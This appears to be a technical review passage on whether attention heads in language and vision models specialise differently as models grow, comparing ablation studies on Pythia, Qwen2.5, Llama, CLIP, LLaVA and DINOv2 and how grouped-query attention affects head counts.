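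They searched for the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carries information from an altered prompt. This tests sufficiency, unlike removing a few important heads. It also allows for models that use many heads, because the size of the circuit can vary instead of being fixed at five.

The types of heads in these circuits were largely the same at every size. For example, on the sentences about two people, both small and large models had name mover heads, which copy the right name, and copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that the model already predicts strongly. But circuits in larger models needed more components.

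Larger circuits are not necessarily less localized, since they may still take up a smaller share of the model. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

All the models except the smallest performed about equally well on each task, so this comparison is less affected by the differences in baseline accuracy that make the GSM8K results so hard to interpret. The tradeoff is that the tasks are simple. Two of them, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject, depend mainly on feed-forward blocks, so they provide little evidence about heads.

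Heads also acquired their functions at similar points in training. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, regardless of model size. This fits the theory that specialization happens in stages and suggests that more parameters do not make these heads form much sooner. Tigges and colleagues found that models beyond a certain size did not learn the tasks any faster. On the sentences about two people, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

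A model can keep a function even when the heads that perform it change. During training, some heads gradually stopped performing their function and others began performing it, but the model's performance and overall algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who follows one head could conclude that specialization has disappeared when other heads now perform the same function.

The same type of head can also have a different effect in another model. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads lower the score of the right name, which makes the model's answers worse. In the Pythia models, both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the wrong name, which is the one that occurs twice.

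These results on copying, counting and grammar suggest that the steps of a simple algorithm persist as models grow. But name movers, like concept induction heads, specialise in an operation, so they are not evidence that a larger model would keep a head for colours or countries.

### Swearing and word senses

Only two of these comparisons come close to testing semantic specialization. Bair and colleagues' swearing test extends to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the largest model in these ablation experiments. *Start Making Sense(s)* ablated heads for word senses only in models with 14 and 410 million parameters. Neither study compared heads for colours, countries or similar categories across sizes.

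#### A head for swear words

In Llama 3.1 8B, all four search methods that Bair and colleagues tried ranked the same head, L11H2, first for swearing. Removing that head alone reduced the number of swear words by 82% and lowered the average score on the general benchmarks by only 0.2 points. Single heads had a much weaker effect on mathematics and code. The swearing result shows that a model with over a thousand heads can still depend on one of them for a narrow kind of output.

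But all 12 prompts asked the model to name swear words, for example to filter them out of blog comments. Without the head, the model might refuse such requests or replace letters with asterisks while still understanding the words. Researchers would need other prompts, such as questions about which of two words is ruder, to tell whether the head handles the meaning of swear words or compliance with the request.

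The results also show no trend with model size. Removing five heads reduced swearing by 73% in the 1B Llama model, 36% in the 3B and 80% in the 8B, with standard deviations of 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Among the Qwen models, the 7B had the largest reduction. With only 12 prompts and three seeds, the differences between sizes could easily be noise.

#### Heads for telling word senses apart

*Start Making Sense(s)*, a study of word senses, found that one sign of specialization became stronger with model size while another became weaker. It took pairs of phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", measured the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb", and tested how well these distances predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. At each model's best layer, the distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model,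 52% for the 410-million-parameter model and 60% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the best in the Pythia family. The corresponding figure for agreement between people was 64%.

The study then looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it, which determines the meaning of "lamb". To check whether such heads simply attend to the previous word, whatever it is, the researchers inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". They also used other grammatical constructions, in which a verb determines the meaning, as in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case".

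The small model had two promising heads. One attended to "of" in "friendly sort of lamb", which showed that it followed position. The other still attended to "friendly", but neither head worked reliably when the informative word was a verb or a noun. In the larger model, several heads attended to the informative word in all the constructions, even when other words were inserted. Judged by their attention, these heads were better specialised for this task than any head in the small model.

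Ablation seemed to show the opposite. The researchers set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes all its attention scores equal, so the head averages over all the words it can attend to instead of selecting one. Compared with doing the same to control heads in the same layer, this lowered the small model's performance by about 21% of its original level. In the larger model, the drop was about 0.7%, averaged over layers, and the difference from the control heads was only marginally significant on this measure.

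The contrast may arise partly because the larger model has 384 heads, whose functions may overlap, while the small model has 24. Ablating the six best heads separately and together would help test this.

It is also unclear whether these heads respond to meaning. The study did not test whether they treat "marinated lamb" differently from "marinated pork", in which "pork" has only one relevant sense. If they attend to "marinated" just as strongly in both phrases, they may connect nouns with their modifiers in general. The larger model would then have heads that are better at tracking this grammatical relation, which would help it tell word senses apart without any head that specialises in them.

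## Comparisons across sizes of vision-language and vision models

Researchers have compared heads for colours or places across sizes of models that link images and text, but not across sizes of language models. Most of this work uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and other groups have since retrained on open data. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its caption. To classify a photograph, a researcher encodes sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

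Because images and text share one embedding space, researchers can compare the output of a head in the image encoder with any sentence, whereas Head Pursuit is limited to single tokens.

### Describing a head in words with TextSpan

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, began by splitting the image's vector into parts. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer with an extra class token, and a matrix P converts the final vector of that token into the shared space. Because the residual stream is a sum, a single head contributes

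c = Σⱼ aⱼ P W_O W_V xⱼ

where aⱼ is the head's attention from the class token to token j. (This again leaves out normalisation.)

They mean-ablated the direct contributions of all feed-forward blocks at once, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points across three model sizes. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, so they examined only those four, although earlier layers may still matter indirectly.

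Their algorithm, TextSpan, then describes each head with sentences from a large pool of image descriptions written by ChatGPT:

1. Record the head's contribution cₖ to each of K images. Encode every sentence as a vector tⱼ and project it onto the space that the head's contributions span.
2. Take the dot product of each sentence with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image: j* = argmaxⱼ Varₖ(tⱼ · cₖ).
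3. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the sentences, so that the next choice has to explain something new.
4. Repeat until the head has enough descriptions.

Using the variance excludes sentences that fit every image equally well. If a head always writes the same vector, that vector's dot product with "a photograph" never changes, so the variance is zero. Head Pursuit adds up absolute overlaps instead, so a constant output can influence which words it selects.

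In the large CLIP model, the first five descriptions for head L22H11 include "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color". Other heads have descriptions of shapes, animals, letters or places. Gandelsman and colleagues also used these labels to choose heads to remove in a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Removing heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%. This is better evidence of specialization than the lists alone, because removing the heads had the effect expected from their labels.

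Vision transformers trained without text have no representation space shared between images and text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* learns a linear map from each component's output into CLIP's space, so its text descriptions of the components depend on the quality of the map.

### Are heads in larger CLIP models more specialised?

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, ran TextSpan on six CLIP models. They labelled five heads by hand, then had ChatGPT label the others in the same style, giving each head one property such as "colors" or "locations". From the labels they calculated two scores:

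- The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads have the same label. Zero means that no two heads share a property.
- The association score is the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the label, as judged by hand.

In the table, B (base) models have about 86 million parameters in the image encoder, and L (large) models have about 304 million. The number after the slash is the width in pixels of the image patches used as tokens. DataComp and LAION-2B are open datasets of captioned images.

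| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Both large models have lower entanglement and higher association than any base model, and Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more interpretable. (At one point their text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than the smaller ones, which contradicts their own table.)

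The LAION-2B models support this conclusion best because they share their training data. Their association scores correspond to 8 of the 48 heads in the last four layers of the base model and 36 of the 64 in the last four layers of the large one. OpenAI's models support it much less. Their best base model has 21 coherent heads out of 48, which is proportional to 28 out of 64, and the large model has 29, only one more.

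Training data also matters a great deal. The two B/16 models are the same size, but their association differs by 0.188, almost twice the increase from OpenAI's B/16 to its L/14. Patch size is less likely to explain the large models' advantage. Of OpenAI's two base models, the one with smaller patches has the worse scores, although this is only one pair.

Two features of the method also affect the comparison. The last four layers are a third of a base model but only a sixth of a large one. If semantic heads are most common near the output, the base models' scores include more layers where fewer of these heads would be expected. The entanglement score also penalises duplicates, so two heads that handle only colour raise it even though both are perfectly selective.

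#### A stricter score for the same models

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) later studied the same six models, replacing the manual judgement with three language models. A head's concept consistency score is the number of its five descriptions that all three judges accept as fitting its label. One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand and largely agreed with the judges. The table gives the share of heads in the last four layers at different scores.

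| Model | Score of 5 | Score of 3 or more | Score of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 OpenAI | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| B/32 DataComp | 23% | 63% | 17% |
| B/16 OpenAI | 21% | 79% | 8% |
| B/16 LAION-2B | 27% | 77% | 12% |
| L/14 OpenAI | 25% | 66% | 17% |
| L/14 LAION-2B | 33% | 84% | 5% |

The share of heads with a perfect score rises from B/16 to L/14 by 4 percentage points for one data source and 6 for the other. With a threshold of three, however, OpenAI's large model has a smaller share of consistent heads than either of its base models. It also has twice their share of heads with scores of 0 or 1.

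The association score also used a threshold of three matching descriptions, yet the two studies give very different results. For the LAION-2B B/16 model, the share is 17% in the first study and 77% in the second, even though the second required three judges to be unanimous. The labels may have become broader, since some heads with perfect scores have labels such as "Descriptions" or "Visual", which almost any image caption would fit. This gap between two versions of one method is larger than any difference between base and large models, so the modest increase in perfect scores is weak evidence that size has an effect.

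### Removing the most consistent heads

The 2025 study also tested whether the models need these heads by setting the attention weights of every head with a perfect score to zero. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the models then lost when classifying small photographs of objects (CIFAR-100), photographs of dishes (Food-101) and photographs from 211 countries by country (Country-211).

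| Model | Heads zeroed | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Country-211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 OpenAI | 8 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| B/32 DataComp | 11 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| B/16 OpenAI | 10 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| B/16 LAION-2B | 13 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| L/14 OpenAI | 16 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| L/14 LAION-2B | 21 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The large models lose more heads than the B/16 models but much less accuracy on the first two tests. Madasu and colleagues suggest that large models are more redundant or spread their representations over more heads. Accuracy may also understate the damage to the large models, since they start from higher scores and can probably lose more confidence before they make mistakes. On Country-211, where even OpenAI's large model is right only 32% of the time, the losses are closer together. The large models still lose a smaller share of their starting scores, 27% and 38%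 compared with 53% and 63% for the B/16 models. The DataComp model can lose very little accuracy on this test because it starts at 4.4%.

Redundancy also seems to depend on the training data. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard-to-classify photographs, OpenAI's large model loses 2.3 points, while the large model trained on LAION-2B loses 11.4.

As a control, Madasu's team zeroed equal numbers of random heads. This did less damage than zeroing the consistent heads, and the difference was smaller in larger models. But they do not report matching the random heads by layer. Six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's B/16 model are in the last layer, whose output goes almost directly into the image's vector, so position could explain some of their importance. Zeroing heads with low scores can also do damage. In the LAION-2B B/16 model, zeroing the six heads with scores of 0 or 1 lowered accuracy on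 CIFAR-10, a simpler test of object recognition, by 7.4 points, while zeroing the thirteen with perfect scores lowered it by 3.9.

The best evidence for semantic specialization comes from removing the heads for one concept. In OpenAI's B/16 model, zeroing the location heads lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while zeroing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. Only one head in that model has a perfect score and the label "Locations", so a single head may account for most of this loss. OpenAI's large model has at least three such heads. A larger model could therefore appear to depend less on any one location head simply because it has several. But the LAION-2B B/16 model also has three, so the number does not depend on size alone.

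### Head Pursuit on models with 12 and 13 billion parameters

Basile and colleagues tested sign flips on attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, then repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table gives the results for 8, 16 and 32 heads, in that order, relative to the unmodified model. The upper rows show classification accuracy, and the last three rows show how often words for a concept appeared in captions.

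| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 / 0.28 / 0.12 | 0.97 / 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.01 / 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.78 / 0.25 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Textures | 1.01 / 0.94 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.23 / 0.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Colour words | 0.27 / 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.23 / 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.33 / 0.41 / 1.06 |
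| Sentiment words | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.03 | 0.25 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.59 / not reported |
| Quantity words | 0.84 / 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.33 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.66 / 0.72 |

The same number of heads can have the same effect in models of different sizes, but this depends on the concept. Using eight heads to suppress colour words works about equally well in both LLaVA models, although eight is 0.8% of the heads in the 7B model and 0.5% of the 1,600 in the 13B. The larger model's captions also keep 97% of their quality. This is some of the clearest evidence that a larger model can still have a few heads that control one area of meaning.

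Flipping 8 heads eliminates the 7B model's accuracy on traffic signs, while the 13B model keeps 85% of its accuracy with 16 heads flipped and fails only with 32. Either redundancy or a poor ranking of heads could explain the 13B result, as with textures in the 7B model. On textures, flipping 8 or 16 heads does more damage in the 13B model than in the 7B model, so the apparent redundancy of the 7B model's texture heads does not always increase with size.

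Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Flipping even a random set of 32 heads, over 4% of its 768, does serious harm, lowering accuracy on traffic signs to 0.41 and caption quality to 0.25. Colour words also return to their normal frequency when the number of chosen heads rises from 8 to 32. Basile and colleagues found that small sets usually worked better in models with fewer heads.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. The 13B version of LLaVA-NeXT uses Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama, so it differs from the Mistral version in architecture and training data as well as size. Mistral and Gemma share keys and values between heads, but Vicuna does not.

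### Where larger vision transformers look

Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A^2*, report that larger vision transformers localize less well, but they use "localize" in another sense, to mean how much of the class token's attention in the last layer falls inside a box around the main object. They studied self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions. In Meta's DINOv2 family, this share on Waterbirds falls from 82.0% at 21 million parameters to 76.4% at 86 million, 65.0% at 300 million and 60.8% at 1.1 billion. In DINOv3, it is 76.7% at 21 million and 57.7% at 6.7 billion. The smallest model also did best in the other three self-supervised families. CLIP models showed no consistent trend.

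Rammohan and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads, so their localization result shows where attention falls in the image but not which heads put it there. For example, a small model with two heads that each put 70% of their attention on the object would average 70%. A larger model with one head that puts 95% on the object and another that puts 5% there and the rest on the background would average only 50%, even though its heads are more specialised.

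*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes some heads that consistently attend to foreground objects and others that attend to the background just as consistently, across many kinds of scene. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that individual heads in DINOv2 already capture different semantic features within an image.

Rammohan and colleagues tried other ways of combining the 24 heads in the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model, such as using only the six most focused. Attention became more concentrated, but image crops chosen with it were no easier to classify, because it was concentrated on objects other than the main one. This is compatible with heads specialising in different parts of a scene.

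Their layer-by-layer results are more relevant to comparisons of heads. The largest DINOv2 model attends to the object best in layer 32 of 40, whereas the two smallest do so in their last layer. By the largest model's last layer, the share of attention inside the box has dropped by about 13 points on Waterbirds, and more than half of the class token's attention goes to registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The last layers of small and large models may therefore serve different functions, which is a problem for studies that compare only the last four layers of CLIP models. Comparing layers at several relative depths would help, although TextSpan is less informative about early heads, which contribute little directly to the image's vector.

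## How sharing keys and values between heads changes the picture

In the original transformer design, multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Pythia models use this design. In most newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so a researcher who removes one "head" may be removing a single unit or a group of seven. This makes head counts hard to compare between designs. One recent study concludes that sharing has a greater effect than model size on how concentrated a capability is.

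### Grouped-query attention

When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and reads them again for each new token. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention (GQA) to reduce this cost. It divides the query heads of a layer into groups, and all the heads in a group use the same keys and values, which together form a key-value head. If each group has r query heads, query head h uses key-value head g = ⌊h/r⌋, which is h/r rounded down, and computes

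aᵢⱼʰ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢʰ · kⱼᵍ / √d )

headʰ(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼʰ W_Oʰ W_Vᵍ xⱼ

Each head has its own queries and output matrix W_Oʰ and shares its keys and value matrix W_Vᵍ with the other heads in its group. Two heads in a group can therefore attend to different tokens and write different vectors, but they read the same values. With one query head per group, GQA is the same as MHA.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Each group therefore has seven query heads. Heads 0 to 6 share the first key-value head, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on. Each key and each value consists of 128 numbers, so the model stores

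2 · 28 · 4 · 128 = 28,672

numbers per token, the figure that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also gives. With MHA it would store 200,704. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 7.3 gigabytes instead of 51.4.

This saving reduces quality only slightly. Ainslie and colleagues converted Google's T5 XXL model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then training it for another 5% of its original steps. With eight key-value heads per layer, the converted model scored an average of 47.1 points on seven datasets, compared with 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per example instead of 1.51.

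Sharing keys and values limits what the heads in a group can do separately. If the 128 numbers in a group's value vector do not encode whether a word is a colour, none of the seven heads can pass that information on. Duplicate heads may also form more easily, because two heads in a group produce the same weighted sum of values whenever their queries match, whereas two MHA heads would also need matching keys and values.

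### Latent attention and the designs in use

DeepSeek's models use another design, multi-head latent attention. In the notation of *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), slightly simplified, a layer first compresses each residual-stream vector into a much shorter one, and every head computes its own keys and values from that:

cⱼ = W_D xⱼ, kⱼʰ = W_Kʰ cⱼ, vⱼʰ = W_Vʰ cⱼ

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the model stores only cⱼ and a short additional key that encodes position. Zeroing cⱼ removes the values of every head in the layer, whereas zeroing one head's values leaves the other heads unchanged.

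There is little evidence on how latent attention affects specialization. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) reports that all five induction heads in a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters and 192 heads were in layer 12. Earlier work had found induction heads in several layers of MHA models, so the researchers suggest that the shared vector makes induction heads cluster. They did not train an MHA model for comparison, and they call the result an initial data point.

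MHA heads can also gather in one layer by chance. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small MHA model six times, with different random seeds, to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, the four heads that stood out were all in layer 0. In the other five, they were spread over two or three of the last three layers.

Multi-head attention (MHA) has almost disappeared from large open models. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the attention designs in a gallery of 138 language models as of late 2026. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention (GQA) or a close relative, 36 use latent attention or a close relative, and only 4 use MHA, none with more than 7 billion parameters. Several entries are versions of the same model, so the counts are only a rough measure of how common each design is.

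A model family can also use different attention designs at different sizes. OLMo 3 uses MHA at 7 billion parameters and GQA at 32 billion, so comparing the two would not separate the effect of sharing from the effect of size. Even when a family keeps GQA, the number of query heads per key-value head can vary. In Qwen2.5 it is seven at 0.5 billion parameters, six at 1.5 billion and seven at 7 billion. The number also varies between families, and *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists four for Llama 3.2 1B.

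Some newer models have few ordinary attention layers. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), only one in four layers in Qwen3.5 uses full attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design without softmax attention, so they lack the kind of heads that most ablation studies examine.

### What one ablation removes

Setting the values of one key-value head to zero removes the output of every query head in its group, because each query head then computes a weighted sum of zeros. This disables 7 of the 28 query heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and 6 of the 12 in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 2 key-value heads per layer.

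The table shows how large a step this is. For the Pythia models, the last column refers to removing one ordinary head.

| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Share of query heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 144 | 0.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 384 | 0.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 0.9% |

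Suppose that a capability depends equally on seven heads, whose contributions add up. In an MHA model, a researcher has to ablate six of them to remove at least 80% of the capability. In a GQA model where the seven heads form one group, the researcher still has to ablate six query heads, but ablating the one key-value head they share is also enough. Counting key-value ablations would therefore make the capability look six times as concentrated in the GQA model, even though it is spread over seven heads in both models.

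If the seven heads were in seven different groups of Qwen2.5-7B, removing six of them by ablating their values would also remove 36 other heads. The count of removed heads would still be six, but much of the damage could come from heads unrelated to the capability.

### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification (the sentences about Mary and John), induction on random tokens, and factual recall. The recall test covered ten domains with 493 short facts, such as the capital of France or the country sushi comes from.

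Venkatesh ranked the heads for each task, ablated them in that order, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage. For facts, he did this once with the facts each model knew and once with the facts all three models in the family knew.

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
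| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The figure for Pythia-160M on induction means little, because the model could not do the task in the first place.

Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a capability is. Qwen2.5-7B needs fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B on every task, although it is about five times as large. He argues that GQA forces the heads in a group to use the same values, which creates a bottleneck that MHA models do not have. Since most large models now share keys and values, he suggests they may be easier to study than researchers expect.

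#### The unit of ablation

The Qwen counts seem to refer to key-value heads. Venkatesh writes that ablating a key-value head removes all the query heads that share it. The five top-ranked heads for names in the 1.5B model, heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, all share one key-value head. Part of the difference between the families must therefore come from how many query heads each ablation removes.

The name results show how much this could matter. Removing the most important head lowered the right name's lead over the other name by 0.11, 0.23 and 0.25 logits in the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest, and by 0.77, 1.86 and 0.95 logits in the Qwen models. Dividing the Qwen figures by the number of query heads in each group gives 0.11, 0.31 and 0.14, which are close to Pythia's. One query head could still produce a group's whole effect, but the experiment cannot show whether it does.

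The Qwen models might even depend on a larger share of their heads for induction. If the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B hit six different groups, they removed 36 of 336 query heads, or 10.7%. Pythia-1.4B was equally damaged after losing 22 of 384, or 5.7%. The Qwen share would be smaller if several of the ablations hit the same group.

MHA models do not always need so many ablations either. Xu chose induction heads by their attention patterns and found that a set of three to six was necessary in every model tested. In a 124-million-parameter MHA model, removing six heads cut accuracy on an induction test from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the effect, although the intact model was right only about 4% of the time. Xu measured accuracy, which can collapse while the model still gives the right token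 some probability, whereas Venkatesh measured loss. The gap between 3 heads and 22 may therefore be due to how the studies measured the effect and ranked the heads as much as to differences between the models.

#### Other differences between the families

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models trained with and without it. The conversion method of Ainslie and colleagues could allow a test that takes less compute, since the two versions of a model would share most of their training. But a converted model starts with heads that formed under MHA, so they might not specialise as they would in a model trained with GQA from the start.

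The factual recall prompts also differed, as Pythia had to complete sentences while Qwen answered questions. Pythia-160M kept more than a fifth of its accuracy until it had lost 135 of its 144 heads, so its answers probably depended mostly on its feed-forward blocks.

Another weakness of the results for names is that the intact models hardly preferred the right name. It led by 0.29 to 0.55 logits in the Pythia models and 0.39 to 1.37 in the Qwen models, compared with 3.56 in GPT-2 small on similar sentences. When the lead is only 0.3 logits, a small disturbance can count as 80% damage. Venkatesh also ranked the heads on just 20 sentences, and a noisy ranking probably inflates the counts most in models with many heads.

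In the two LLaVA models, eight colour heads were about as effective in the 13B version, which uses MHA, as in the 7B version, which uses GQA. This is also evidence against a general rule that MHA spreads functions across many heads.

#### No single trend with size

In Venkatesh's data, MHA models do not become steadily more diffuse as they grow. The count rises from 22 to 28 on induction, but on the facts each model knows it falls from 135 to 36 to 4, which brings Pythia-6.9B close to the Qwen models. On shared facts, the count falls and then rises. The sets of known facts also grow from 91 to 357, so the larger Pythia models were given a different and probably harder test.

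Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where factual recall becomes concentrated in a single head in layer 0. According to the paper's text, the 0.5B model needed eight ablations, but the table lists one. If the table is right, the number of ablations stayed the same and only the location changed, from layer 4 to layer 0.

Even if the text is right, two models of neighbouring sizes cannot show whether a change is sudden or gradual. Each size was trained only once, and in Xu's experiment, changing only the random seed moved the main retrieval heads from the first layer to the last ones.

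### Universal heads and the bottleneck in layer 0

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive head for both names and facts is in layer 0. A head that early could be universal, because every later layer depends on its output. Bair and colleagues found universal heads in five of their six models, always in the first two layers and usually among the last heads of the layer. The table gives the change in percentage points after removing one query head. The mathematics, code and language scores each average two tests, and the general score averages four.

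| Model | Head | Mathematics | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1H29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1H31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | L1H23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1H29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | L0H3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | L0H27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

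Without its universal head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence on mathematics problems. It answered every question on one programming benchmark with the same prime-testing function, and on another it printed strings of punctuation. These failures suggest that the head supports coherent output in general. The Qwen heads are less universal, since removing them barely affected the general benchmarks.

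The universal head in Qwen2.5-7B, L0H3, shares its keys and values with the heads that Venkatesh found decisive in that model. His top heads were L0H1 to L0H5 for names and L0H0 for facts, and heads 0 to 6 in that layer all use one key-value head. Removing that key-value head therefore removes L0H3 along with six others, so a large part of the damage to names and facts could reflect general damage to the model. However, Bair and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, so L0H3 may not behave the same way in both studies.

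As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that zeroing values is not always damaging, but the result would be the same if the decisive head were universal. A better control would remove another key-value head in layer 0 and also measure how well the model predicts ordinary text without the decisive head.

Xu's results show how much such controls can matter. In the run where the retrieval heads were in layer 0, removing those four heads lowered retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15%, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 1.71 to 1.82. Removing four other heads in the layer left accuracy unchanged. Removing all 16 heads in the layer lowered accuracy to 13% but raised the loss to 3.96, so it would have been hard to tell a missing circuit from a badly damaged model by retrieval accuracy alone.

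Venkatesh could have run a similar check on his own tasks by removing the decisive layer 0 head and testing induction. The six ablations probably did not include that head, because he ranked the induction heads by their attention patterns, and the strongest in the 1.5B model were around layers 14 to 20.

After losing its top head for names, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored the wrong name 1.03 logits higher than the correct one. This suggests that the damage is not total, because a model that could no longer process the sentence at all would more likely have scored the two names about equally. However, such a model might also favour a name simply because it occurs twice.

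The factual results make it unlikely that this head specialises in an area of meaning. Ablation in layer 0 reduced accuracy to 1.7% in the 1.5B model and 4.8% in the 7B model, on facts ranging from chemistry to sport. Venkatesh attributes these figures to one key-value head in the text but to the whole layer in the table. With accuracy this low across such varied facts, the damage cannot be limited to one domain. The head could be specific to recalling facts or answering questions, or it could be universal.

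A universal bottleneck would also explain why the Qwen results look stable. Venkatesh reports that the same heads came first on both sets of facts in Qwen but not in Pythia, which he takes as a sign that GQA models would be easier to monitor. However, the two sets overlapped much more for Qwen. The 230 facts that all three Qwen models knew made up between 70% and 86% of the facts each one knew. For Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B, the 84 shared facts made up only 32% and 24%.

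### Task heads in the same group

Better evidence that sharing affects specialization comes from ablations of single query heads. Bair and colleagues studied only models that use GQA, and they noticed that heads for the same task sometimes belong to the same group. In Llama 3.2 1B, three of the five heads they found for arithmetic (L11H13, L11H14 and L11H15) share one set of keys and values. Five heads drawn at random from the model's 512 would include three from the same group only about once in 4,300 draws.

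Their rhyming example in Qwen2.5-7B is weaker. Only two of the five heads, L0H24 and L0H25, are in the same group, which would happen in about 8% of random draws. The researchers list heads for more than twenty combinations of model and task, so we would expect one or two such pairs by chance.

Bair and colleagues suggest that a capability may depend on information in the shared keys and values, which several heads use in parallel. In arithmetic, one head might retrieve the first number and another the second, both reading the same kind of value. It would then make more sense to localize the capability to the group than to a single head. The heads in a group could instead be near-duplicates with similar queries.

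Heads in a group are not always interchangeable. The universal heads L1H29 and L1H31 in Llama 3.2 1B share keys and values, yet removing either one almost eliminates the model's ability to do mathematics. Neither can replace the other, so they must differ in where they attend, what they write, or both.

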